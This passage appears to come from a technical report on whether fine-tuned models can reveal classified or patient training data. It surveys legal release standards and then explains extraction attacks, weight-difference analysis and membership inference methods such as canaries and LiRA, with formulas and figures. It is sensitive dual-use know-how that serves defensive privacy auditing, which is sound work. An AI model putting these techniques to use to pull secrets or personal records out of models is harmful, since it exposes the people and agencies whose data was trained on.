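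The privacy rule under HIPAA, a US health law, gives hospitals two ways to turn patient records into data they can share freely. They can remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and telephone numbers, provided they don't know of any way to identify a patient from what is left. Or they can have an expert in statistical methods determine that the risk of identifying a patient is "very small" and document the analysis. The rule doesn't define "very small" numerically.

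The expert considers what an anticipated recipient could do with the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. European regulators consider a wider group of people. If a hospital sends a model to one university under a strict agreement, the expert can concentrate on that university, but if the hospital publishes the weights, the anticipated recipients include everyone. The hospital therefore shouldn't rely on an opinion written for the university if it later publishes the model, because that opinion assessed the risk from a different attacker.

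The rule was written for tables of patient data, and its list of identifiers works badly for model weights, which have no name column to delete. An expert could still apply the second method by measuring what a model reveals about patients. That would satisfy only the privacy rule, and a trusted research environment may have its own conditions for release.

Both standards protect people from being identified, so they are a bad fit for many secrets. For example, a model that revealed a foreign radar's weakness to every user could still count as anonymous under the European standard and carry no risk of identifying a patient under the American one, because the weakness doesn't identify anyone.

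### Contracts that require deletion

Owners can also try to control a model by contract. In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the US government, produced a draft clause on deleting custom models. Deletion is meant to stop a supplier from keeping a copy of a model it built for the government, using government data, after the work ends. The draft doesn't bind a supplier until an agency puts it into a contract, so a reviewer should work from the signed terms.

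A duty to delete is useful because nobody needs to measure what the model retains if every copy is gone. But proving that every copy is gone is difficult. The supplier may have backups, intermediate checkpoints, an adapter stored under another name, or a smaller model trained on the first one's outputs. A clause that covers only "the model" could miss several of these. Courts and regulators can also order deletion, but they face the same difficulty.

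If the agency gave its model to the partner on condition that the partner delete it after a year, the partner would still have a year to extract secret A, and anyone who had learned of the town would still remember it after the partner deleted the file. A promise to delete can shorten the exposure, but whoever releases a model across a security boundary must still judge what it might reveal.

| Standard | Who decides | Attacker assumed | Threshold | Who must make the case |
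|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 505 | The agency's chief AI officer | None specified | "Reasonable potential" to reveal or recreate classified data | Nobody in particular; the officer must decide either way |
| Interim guidance | No single official named | None specified | Compliance with existing law and policy | In practice, whoever proposes the sharing |
| ISOO notice (inputs only) | The agency | None specified | A system accredited for the data | The agency, before staff enter the data |
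| Opinion 28/2024 | The developer, subject to the regulator | Anyone using reasonably likely means, including unintended recipients | "Insignificant" likelihood of obtaining personal data | The developer |
| HIPAA expert determination | A qualified expert | The anticipated recipient | "Very small" risk of identifying a patient | The hospital, through the expert's written analysis |
| Contract duty to delete | The parties, or a court if they disagree | The supplier that might keep a copy | Deletion of everything the contract covers | Depends on the contract |

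### Should a model always keep the highest label of its data?

The simplest policy would be to give a model the highest label of anything used to train it, permanently, whatever the tests show. Directive 505 is less strict because an officer can find that a model has no reasonable potential to reveal its data. But there is a good case for a strict rule. Weights can't be recalled once a partner has copied them. The agency's testers have to find a leak before release, with today's methods and a limited budget, while the partner can wait for better methods of attack. A label based on the training records doesn't depend on the testers' skill, and it is hard for an impatient official to argue with if the records are complete.

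The main objection is that the rule would restrict far more than it needs to. One top secret report out of 50,000 would bar everyone cleared only to secret from using the model, even if nobody could recover a word of that report. The label would also spread to other models. If the model's outputs are top secret, then a second model trained on them has top secret training data, and so does a third trained on the second's outputs. After a few years, an agency might have hardly any useful models below its highest classification level, and staff who need one might turn to something less secure.

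Agencies can avoid much of the strict rule's waste by planning ahead. The agency could leave out the top secret report and fine-tune one copy of the original model on the other 49,999, then train a separate copy on everything for the few people cleared to use it. It could also be strict about the weights and more flexible about outputs, because a classification officer can read a paragraph and mark it lower but can't do the same with weights. A smaller model distilled from paragraphs cleared in this way would start with a lower label. These measures cost money and don't lower the label of a model that already exists.

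Supporters of case-by-case release can reply that the strict rule judges a model by what went into it rather than by what can come out. Intelligence agencies already review people's writing by its contents, so an analyst who has read top secret reports for 20 years can still write an unclassified article. Some models will have retained almost nothing sensitive, and people may die if the agency withholds one from a partner that needs it to detect an attack. Case-by-case review also lets the agency consider who the partner is and whether it will get the weights or only answers to its questions.

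A reviewer can read the whole article but not the whole model, which weakens this comparison. A partner who receives the weights can keep questioning the model indefinitely, so the model is more like the analyst than the article. Case-by-case decisions also depend on who makes them, and the chief AI officer who judges whether a model might reveal secrets must now also promote the sharing of weights. Directive 505 assigns ODNI to reconcile agencies' conflicting determinations, but if only one agency wants to release a model, there may be no conflicting determination to reconcile.

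Defenders of case-by-case release can meet this objection by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the model. That party would have to show that the risk is small against a named attacker with a stated form of access, as a developer in Europe must when claiming that a model is anonymous. An official with no stake in the release would decide, and would refuse if the evidence were inconclusive. With these changes the two policies would often give the same result, because a model would keep its highest label until someone had justified a lower one.

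The strict rule and case-by-case review would still differ when the tests look good but the secret is short and its disclosure would do grave harm. The strict rule seems better when full weights are going to an uncleared partner, since a mistake is permanent and secret A takes up only about 10 bits. Case-by-case review makes more sense for query access inside government, where the agency keeps control of the model. Even there, the official needs evidence that distinguishes a model that has lost the secret from one that merely didn't produce it during the test.

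## Extraction attacks: trying to get the data back

The most direct way to get that evidence is an extraction attack, an attempt to make a model reproduce its training data. The agency's own testers have an advantage over a hostile partner because they know what the reports contain. They can recognise a leak and can prompt the model with passages that outsiders don't have. When an attack fails, they also need to know how close it came to succeeding.

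### Planting a secret and looking for it

Testers can plant a canary, a made-up secret, in the training data and check later whether the model leaks it. If the canary is random, the model can only have learned it from the planted text. Carlini, Liu and colleagues developed this method in *The Secret Sharer* (2018) and used it on Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails.

Suppose the canary is a four-digit door code. The tester computes the probability that the trained model gives to each of the 10,000 possible codes and ranks them. If the true code has rank r among N candidates, then

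exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r

A model that never saw the canary puts the true code in the top half of the list about half the time, so its median exposure is about 1. A code ranked first has the maximum exposure, 13.3. A code ranked 40th has an exposure of 8. The model might never produce that code in conversation, but someone trying the codes in ranked order would open the door on the 40th try.

The testers can rank the 1,000 towns for secret A in the same way, but they have to compare the ranking with the original model's. If the original ranks the right town 50th and the fine-tuned model ranks it second, exposure has risen from 4.3 to 9.0.

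The result of a canary test depends heavily on how testers plant the canary. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, the model underlying EdgeRunner 20B, to sort bank customers' queries. They planted 64 canaries, each linking an invented customer to a four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer. When the training input hid the code, median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances. When the input showed the code, the model learned to copy it, and median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64.

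The agency's model trains on the reports as running text, so it has to predict the town the first time a report names it, much as it would have to predict the hidden code. Later mentions in the same report are easier to predict because the model can copy the first, so they may add little.

Exposure also depended on when canaries appeared in training. With a constant step size, the median exposure was 3.68 for canaries that appeared eight times in the first fifth of training, and the maximum for those that appeared eight times in the last fifth. When the step size shrank during training, as is common, early canaries had the higher median, 8.76 compared with 1.32 for late ones. Exposure also depended on how often other canaries appeared. The median for canaries that appeared four times was 3.36 when every canary appeared four times, but it reached the maximum when some of the others appeared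 more often.

The agency therefore can't plant one canary and treat its exposure as an estimate for secret A. It would need many canaries that match the real secrets in form, timing and number of appearances. It also has to plant them before training, so if its model is already finished, it must train a second copy. A separate copy is also safer, because heavily repeated canaries made the model retain other canaries more strongly and might do the same with real secrets.

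### Giving the model the start of a passage

Testers can also try to extract the training data itself. They usually give the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. The software always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so each passage has a single yes-or-no result.

A single token can make this test miss a memorized passage. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open research model. The model's top choice matched the true text for 36 tokens in a row, but the next true token was only its second choice. The greedy output diverged from the text there, so the test counted a failure. When the software instead chose each token at random from the 40 most probable, weighted by probability, the model had a 16.2%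 chance of producing the whole passage, so a user would need about six tries on average.

Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability q that one try produces the passage. Nobody has to run the model thousands of times to find q. The tester feeds in the true passage once, reads off the probability of each token given the ones before it, and multiplies them. The chance of at least one success in n independent tries is then

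1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Chance per try (q) | 1 try | 1,000 tries | 5,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 63% | over 99% |
| 0.01 | 1% | over 99.99% | practically certain |

A single-try test would almost certainly miss a passage with q = 0.001, yet a partner who makes 5,000 tries will almost certainly get it. Those tries take 50 days if the agency keeps the weights and allows 100 queries a day, but a partner who holds the weights has no daily limit.

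How strongly q = 0.001 indicates retention depends on the length of the secret. For a 50-token passage, it means the model gave the true tokens an average probability of about 87% each, which is very unlikely unless the model has seen the passage. For secret A, it is no evidence of retention, because a model choosing at random among 1,000 towns also has q = 0.001.

Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a public archive in Pythia's training data. The greedy test extracted 1.3% of them from the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and 3.07% from the one with 12 billion. With as many tries as needed, the figures rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. The greedy test can also overstate what a user is likely to extract in a few tries. For the smaller model, the share of passages that a user had at least an even chance of extracting reached 1.3% only after about 17 tries.

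To check that these weren't lucky guesses, they ran the same measurement on 10,000 emails from another archive, which served as unseen text. Even with 500,000 tries, only 0.3% of these emails had a 90% chance of appearing in the output, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages.

### Whole books from open-weight models

In the largest test of this kind, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books (*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*). They moved through each book 10 characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens from each position, and computed the probability that the model would produce the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.001.

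Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books, but there were exceptions. When the researchers tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, they could extract only about 0.6% of passages chosen at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. But extracted passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the researchers generated a nearly exact copy of the whole novel from its first few words. Extracted passages covered less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel in the same collection, at the thresholds they reported.

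An average can therefore hide a complete leak. If the agency's model had memorised one report in full and no others, a random sample of 500 reports would have a 1% chance of including it. The agency has all 50,000 reports and can compute q for passages from each, so it has little reason to rely on a sample.

Longer prompts also extracted much more text. Llama 3.1 70B yielded about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when prompted with 50 tokens of the book, and nearly 80% when prompted with 800. The longer prompts did not produce false alarms. For a novel published after the model's training, no passage came near the threshold at any prompt length, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

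These figures are a poor guide to the agency's reports. People quote *Harry Potter* all over the internet, so Llama's training data probably contained parts of it many times, while the secret reports should exist nowhere else. The study is more useful for showing how unevenly a model can memorise its training data.

Exact matching also undercounts the passages that can be extracted. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counts outputs that differ from the original by a few tokens. Including these raised the share of Wikipedia passages that could be extracted from OLMo 2 32B, an open model, from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some passages that had no chance of being extracted exactly had more than an 85% chance of being extracted with small differences. A slightly altered report would usually harm the agency as much as an exact copy.

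Commercial models have filters and training meant to stop them reciting books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports attempts to get books out of four such models, with mixed success. A model with these safeguards may still retain the text. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that further fine-tuning such models on other writing could make them reproduce up to 85–90% of some books.

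### Patient records

Early medical results were reassuring. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, on hospital notes. The notes had no real names, so the researchers inserted invented ones and tested whether the model could link 27,906 patients to their conditions. When given a patient's name, the basic model scored 0.61, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A ranking of conditions by frequency scored 0.93. Putting the patient's name in every sentence of the notes barely raised the model's score.

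The study recovered very little from that model with simple questions, but it warned that stronger attacks might recover more. The model also fills in blanks, which makes it less suited to reciting long passages than today's models, which write continuations.

Newer models have leaked much more. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System to diagnose disease. The models reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, the legal term for details that can identify patients. Depending on the test, between 2% and 30% of outputs contained a run of 30 tokens from the training data. When the researchers read 200 outputs, they found 98 further cases of potentially sensitive information, such as diagnoses and family relationships, that standard definitions of protected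 information don't cover.

Some of what looks like memorisation was in the model before fine-tuning. In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed the answer options from medical exam questions and checked whether models could supply them. After fine-tuning on the questions, gpt-oss-20b reproduced 18.8% of the options exactly, but the original model already reproduced 14.2%. Fine-tuning added 4.6 percentage points, so a tester who looked only at the fine-tuned model would have overstated its effect fourfold.

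Some of the text that a model reproduces is also harmless. The same website disclaimer appeared 192 times in 800 passages that a medical model had reproduced from guidelines and research literature. An agency's reports probably share headings and standard warnings too, and reproducing them reveals little. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) separates such boilerplate from details specific to one patient, and varies what the attacker knows, from public demographics to privileged clinical data.

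Telling a memorised diagnosis from a sound medical inference is harder. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) studied EHRMamba2, a model trained on sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests instead of written notes. They gave the model part of a patient's record, without the codes directly related to a sensitive condition, and had it continue the record many times. They flagged a patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

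The model flagged no patients when given only their age, but when given their first 50 codes, it flagged 202 for mental health conditions, correctly for 72% of them. A correct prediction may come from sound medical inference rather than memorization. For example, the model predicted HIV for a flagged patient with a very low count of a certain immune cell, which is common in people with HIV. Its prediction of alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old is more suspicious, because the prompt revealed little about the patient except a history of falls.

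Tonekaboni and colleagues then changed only the patient's age. If the prediction vanished after a small change, the model had probably memorised that patient. In the two cases they illustrate, the prediction held at similar ages, which suggests that the model had learned a general pattern. However, the remaining codes could still identify the patient, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Retraining without that patient would give a more direct comparison but take much more computation.

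The agency could use the same idea for secret B. If the fine-tuned model generates the claim that heavy rain blinds the foreign radar, testers can ask it about other radars. If it gives the same answer for all of them, it may only be repeating that rain interferes with radar, something the original model could also generate.

### What makes a model leak more

*FictionalQA* (2025) describes the finding that repetition increases memorisation as the most widely corroborated result in the field, and adds that larger models memorise more and need fewer repetitions. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters needed about 64 exposures to a passage before it could reproduce much of it, and larger models needed fewer.

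Training for more passes through the data also repeats each document more often. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), models with 1 to 13 billion parameters memorised on average less than 1% of 200 documents after up to six passes, while two models with 70 billion memorised 47% and 67% after six. A model with 405 billion learned the documents more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter models, probably because its training settings didn't suit its size, so a reviewer can't judge the risk from the number of parameters alone.

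In three passes, the agency's model would be trained on secret A three times and secret B 900 times. It has 8 billion parameters, so the *Democratizing AI* results suggest that it would memorise few reports word for word. But a model can memorise a short secret well before it memorises a whole document. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested one model with 1.7 billion parameters on canaries that appeared four times. Depending on which other canaries they planted, these canaries ranged from hard to detect to easy to extract in many cases.

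The number of passes therefore matters most for secret A. Going from one pass to ten raises its exposures from one to ten, roughly the range in which those canaries became extractable. Secret B gets 300 exposures in a single pass, so training for less time would do little to protect it. The agency would have to remove B from the reports or accept that the model will probably learn it.

The agency may be able to catch some memorisation during training. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) tracked models over eight training passes and found that they often reproduced fragments of a passage before they could recite all of it. Engineers could watch for these fragments and stop training early. The warning was less dependable for a smaller, 1.4-billion-parameter model, where partial memorisation fell for passages it memorised late.

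Training an adapter instead of all the weights appears to reduce memorisation, but studies differ on how reliably. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found significantly less memorisation with low-rank adapters than with full fine-tuning, and the usual effects of model size and duplicated data did not follow the same trend. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that memorisation with these adapters rose with model size, but stayed low for methods that train only an artificial prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged. An agency should therefore test its own adapter, using both short secrets and long passages.

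Further training on other material may not remove what a model has memorised. Li and colleagues found that up to 87% of the content models had memorised from medical texts remained after fine-tuning on new medical tasks.

### What holding the weights adds

A partner who holds the weights can compare the fine-tuned model with its public base, which can reveal something about the reports even if the partner doesn't know what to ask.

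In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its pre-fine-tuning version on the same 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and compared their activations, the internal values a model computes as it processes text. The average difference over the first few tokens pointed to words connected with the training subject. When they added this difference to the model's activations as it generated text, the output resembled the training data.

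They then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. With five queries to the models, the agent identified the broad subject in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 queries. For finer details, such as particular false facts, the figures were 30% and 1%. The method also worked when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with an earlier ancestor instead of its immediate parent, so keeping the exact starting version private might not help much.

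This is a serious concern for the agency, because thousands of intelligence reports on related subjects are a fairly narrow dataset. A partner might learn that the agency was watching a certain port even if no prompt makes the model recite a report. The traces weakened greatly when Minder and colleagues mixed in ordinary web text. With equal amounts of web and specialised text, their agents no longer reliably identified the subject. Some models also learned the specialised material less well, and the researchers couldn't rule out other traces. Mixing in public text could therefore help hide what the agency was watching, but the agency couldn't conclude from this that secret A was gone too.

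Other methods compare the original and fine-tuned models in different ways. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the two models give to each possible next token, and ranks the tokens by their importance to the fine-tuned model. *WARP* (2026) estimates what share of the training data came from each subject, using only the two sets of weights and some labelled examples from the same source as the training data. An outside partner wouldn't normally have examples from the agency's archive, but a former employee might.

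A more ambitious attack tries to recover the training data from the weights. Nobody can split the change that training makes to the weights into the contributions of individual documents, so *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) searches public text for passages whose gradients, added together, point in the same direction as that change.

They tested this on a model that sorts news articles into four subjects. A new model trained on the passages they selected reached 80% accuracy, compared with about 65% for one trained on random passages and 88% for one trained on the real data. The method did worse on a task with 14 categories, reaching 60% against 88%.

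The selected passages were substitutes for the training data and contained none of the original articles. If a partner tried this on the agency's model, it would get public articles on similar subjects, which might reveal the agency's interests but probably not the location of the safe house. The risk is greater if the partner already has a collection of leaked documents. When the researchers added the real training data to the pool, their selections came closer to it, and they concluded that an attacker might be able to locate the true data this way, which would be close to a membership test.

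### What extraction misses

Most extraction tests compare the output with a known passage, so they work best for text the model can recite. Secret B appears in 300 reports, probably in many different wordings. The model may be unable to complete any of those reports but still reveal, when asked, that the radar is useless in a downpour. An exact-match test would miss this leak. Li and colleagues found up to twice as many possible cases of memorisation when they counted similar wording or meaning. Such looser measures help, but direct questions are a better test for B.

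The results also depend on the prompts testers use. If the report containing secret A uses the phrase "the property is located in", the model may complete that phrase correctly but fail when asked about a safe house. Stronger methods can find data that simpler ones miss. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes an attack that recovered 21% of the invented patient records a model was supposed to have unlearned. Ordinary prompting of the model before unlearning had recovered only 14%.

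Testers have even less to work with when a secret, like the date of the unit's move, appears in no document. The model has no passage to complete, and the testers may not know there is a date to ask about.

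## Membership inference: testing whether a record was used

In membership inference, the tester starts with a complete record and judges from the model's behaviour whether that record was in its training data. Unlike an extraction attack, this doesn't require the model to reproduce the record. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to apply this method to machine-learning models. One of its datasets held hospital discharge records, where merely being in the data is sensitive.

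The agency already knows which reports it used. It runs the test to find out how often somebody else could tell. Secret B would still be in the model even if a strong attack couldn't distinguish reports the model trained on from reports it didn't.

### Comparing models with and without the record

Training lowers a model's loss on its training text, so the simplest attack flags any record with a low loss. But some text, such as a report made up of standard headings and warnings, is easy to predict and has a low loss in any model. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues tested this attack on a model that sorts small photographs, using equal numbers of members (pictures from its training data) and non-members. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the attack should be most reliable, only 48% were members.

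Their own method, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), allows for how hard each record is to predict:

1. Train many reference models on random halves of a pool of records, so that about half of the models train on any given record.
2. Measure each reference model's loss on the record.
3. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the losses of those that didn't.
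4. Measure the target model's loss on the record, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.
5. Flag the record as a member if this ratio exceeds a threshold, set high enough that the test rarely flags non-members.

Suppose the reference models trained on a certain report have an average loss of 2.7 bits per token on it, and the others average 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. The agency's model has a loss of 2.75. This is 0.5 standard deviations from the first average and 2.5 from the second, so the ratio is e³, or about 20. A report full of boilerplate might have an average loss of 1.2 in both groups. The simple attack would flag it, but its ratio would be close to 1.

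Carlini and colleagues used 256 reference models in most of their experiments, but the same set can be used to test every record in the pool. An attacker can also train only models without the record and check how unusual the target model's loss on the record would be among them. In the example, about 0.6% of such models would have a loss of 2.75 or lower. This version takes less compute, and it found at most a fifth fewer members when the researchers allowed one false alarm per 1,000 non-members.

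The computation needed to train reference models is a serious obstacle for staff who review models in a trusted research environment. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, say that 50 to 100 reference models are usually trained, and look for less computationally demanding ways to screen out risky models first. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) describes a way to approximate a set of adapter-trained reference models without training each one.

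The agency can probably run the full method, because it only has to repeat the fine-tuning. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Three passes through 20 million tokens would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or a few hours on one modern AI chip. Training 100 reference models would therefore take a few hundred chip-hours.

### Why a few confident hits matter more than average accuracy

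Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A determines with certainty whether a person's record was used for 0.1% of people, and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but A fully exposes that 0.1%, while B is practically useless.

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" therefore recommends measuring the true-positive rate (the share of members that an attack flags) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it flags by mistake). On the photograph model, the simple loss attack had an accuracy of 59.4% but found 0.0% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. LiRA's accuracy was only slightly higher, at 63.8%, but it found 8.4% of members at the same false-positive rate.

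Many studies report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Because the AUC is an average, it can hide a small number of records that the attack identifies with certainty.

Even a low false-positive rate produces many mistakes when members are rare. Suppose the agency had trained on 1,000 stolen memos, and the ministry that wrote them gets hold of the model and tests all 100,000 memos in its archive. Members make up 1% of the archive. With a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test flags 50 of the 1,000 stolen memos and 99 of the other 99,000, so about one flagged memo in three is a member. In general,

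share of flagged records that are members = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of candidates that are members, T is the true-positive rate and F is the false-positive rate. If F were 1%, only about one flagged memo in 21 would be a member. If half the archive had been stolen, 98% of the flagged memos would be. Researchers usually test attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, so a reader who applies their accuracy figures to a large archive will trust the flags far too much.

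A list in which one in three memos was stolen would still be valuable to the ministry, because a memo picked at random had only a 1% chance of having been stolen. Investigators can look for an employee who had access to an unusual number of the 149 flagged memos.

### Weak results on large models, and some misleading strong ones

Early membership inference attacks on large language models performed poorly. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on the Pythia models, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters. Apart from computer code, no type of text gave an AUC above 0.6. The models had made only about one pass over a very large training set, so no single text had much effect on them. Members and non-members also shared much of their wording. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia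 articles outside the training data also appeared somewhere in it.

Some earlier studies had reported much better results. Duan and colleagues traced this to a difference in date between the members and non-members. If the members are articles from before 2017 and the non-members are from after 2023, an attack can do well just by checking whether an article mentions recent events. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) identifies eight text and image evaluation datasets with such flaws. On these datasets, methods that made no use of a model separated members from non-members better than the published attacks did.

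The agency could easily make the same mistake by comparing its training reports with reports written since. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) controls for this by running the same test on a "blind" model that trained on neither group. Any success against that model must come from differences between the groups. For its blind model, the agency could use a copy of the original model fine-tuned on similar public documents, and count only how much better the test does on the model being checked than on the blind one.

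The weak results left open whether the attacks were poor or the models revealed little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to run LiRA properly. The AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 against models trained for one pass over their data, with the usual ratio of data to parameters. This was not much better than guessing, which suggests that such models reveal little about most individual texts.

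Membership inference was clearly more effective when the model had trained on the same data repeatedly. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. The agency's model is more like the repeated case, since its training makes several passes over a small collection.

Results for single records were unstable. In the 140-million-parameter model, the test's result for many texts could flip when the researchers changed only the random seed, which sets the order of the training data. If the agency retrained its model with the reports in a different order, the report containing secret A might go from undetectable to detectable. A result for one trained model therefore doesn't carry over to another, even one trained on the same reports.

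### Fine-tuned models and adapters

Attacks on fine-tuned models work much better. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, need no reference models beyond the public original. Their method looks only at the places where the fine-tuned model's top prediction for the next token is wrong. Where a model already gives the true token a high probability, training has little left to change, so members and non-members look alike. Where the model is wrong, training on a passage pushes up the probability of the true token, often without making it the top choice. The score is

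EZ = P / N

where P adds up all the increases in the true tokens' log-probability at these places, from the original model to the fine-tuned one, and N adds up all the decreases. A high score suggests that the passage was in the training data.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on 10,000 news texts and tested how many they could identify at a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

| Model | All weights trained | Adapter only |
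|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 98.1% | 4.3% |

If the ministry achieved the Llama-2 rates against the agency's model, it would flag 981 of the 1,000 stolen memos and 99 others if the model had been fully fine-tuned, so 91% of its list would be right. If the model had been trained with an adapter, the ministry would flag only 43 stolen memos, and 30% of its list would be right. The agency's model is about the size of Llama-2, but the agency's collection is five times larger than the news texts, which would probably make each record somewhat harder to detect.

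Adapters therefore seem to give real protection, but 4.3% is still 43 times what guessing would achieve. Ilić and colleagues tested only one adapter design, and its advantage shrank as the models grew. Training for less time is no substitute for using an adapter. In a separate test on GPT-2 XL with all its weights trained, they identified 54.1% of members after a single pass through the training data, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

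Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, also found that adapters leak. The best of their 15 attacks reached an AUC of 0.775 on a Llama-2 adapter trained on medical exam questions. They point out that an earlier study, which judged adapters safe, had tried only LiRA, and that attackers can do better by using the public base model as the reference. Two of the four defences they tried reduced the leak without making the model much less useful: dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and leaving certain layers out of the fine-tuning.

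Membership inference against a fine-tuned model can be much more accurate when the attacker also has the checkpoint from before fine-tuning. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) covers language models that fill in many missing words at once instead of writing from left to right. Its attack had an average AUC of 0.902 on one fine-tuned model and 0.942 on another when it could compare them with that checkpoint, but only 0.609 and 0.638 without it. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports near-random results for attacks without a reference model.

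The agency started from a model that anyone can download, so it has to assume an attacker can use the stronger attack. It can still make the attack harder by allowing only queries and returning text without probabilities, since these methods need the probability of every token in the candidate record.

### The records most at risk

A low true-positive rate across all 50,000 reports doesn't mean that each report is safe. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows this with an absurd defence called "name and shame", which publishes whether one particular person is in the data and reveals nothing about anybody else. That person has no privacy, yet the defence passes the usual tests, and its score improves as the dataset grows. If the agency's model fully exposed one report and no others, the true-positive rate would rise by only 0.002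 percentage points.

Real models show a milder form of this behaviour. Aerni and colleagues trained 20,000 models on random halves of a set of 50,000 photographs, which let them measure the risk to each photograph. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA detected 4% of members overall, but it detected the most exposed photograph 99.9% of the time. The photographs most at risk had wrong labels or showed something odd, such as a boat on land or an aeroplane without wings. By analogy, the agency should worry most about reports unlike the rest of its collection, and the only report to mention a safe house could well be one of them.

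Few owners can train 20,000 models. Aerni and colleagues suggest planting several hundred canaries that resemble the most exposed records and training about 64 models, each with a random half of the canaries. In their tests, wrongly labelled pictures gave a rate close to that of the most exposed picture, whereas a random selection of ordinary pictures would have given about 4%. Even the 500 most exposed real pictures averaged only 63%. The canaries should also differ from one another, because a picture of a boat on land is no longer unusual when the training data contains hundreds of them.

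A test on the report that contains a secret can still miss the secret, because the score averages the loss over the whole report. Secret A, the town's name, is a single word in 400 tokens. If the model retained 9 bits about the town, the report's average loss would fall by only 0.02 bits per token, which is too little to detect against the standard deviation of 0.1 in the earlier example. The agency should therefore also run LiRA on the town's name alone, given the words that precede it.

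### Auditing a model by flipping coins

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes a method that requires training only one model. The auditor writes a set of canaries and flips a coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor ranks the canaries by the model's loss on them, guesses that those with the lowest losses were in the training data and those with the highest were not, and makes no guess about the rest. Because the coin flips are independent, many canaries in one training run can provide nearly as much evidence as many training runs.

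Suppose the agency plants canaries in this way and makes 200 guesses. If the model retained nothing about them, about 100 guesses should be right. The chance of getting 150 or more right by luck is less than one in a billion, so that result would be strong evidence that the model had retained something.

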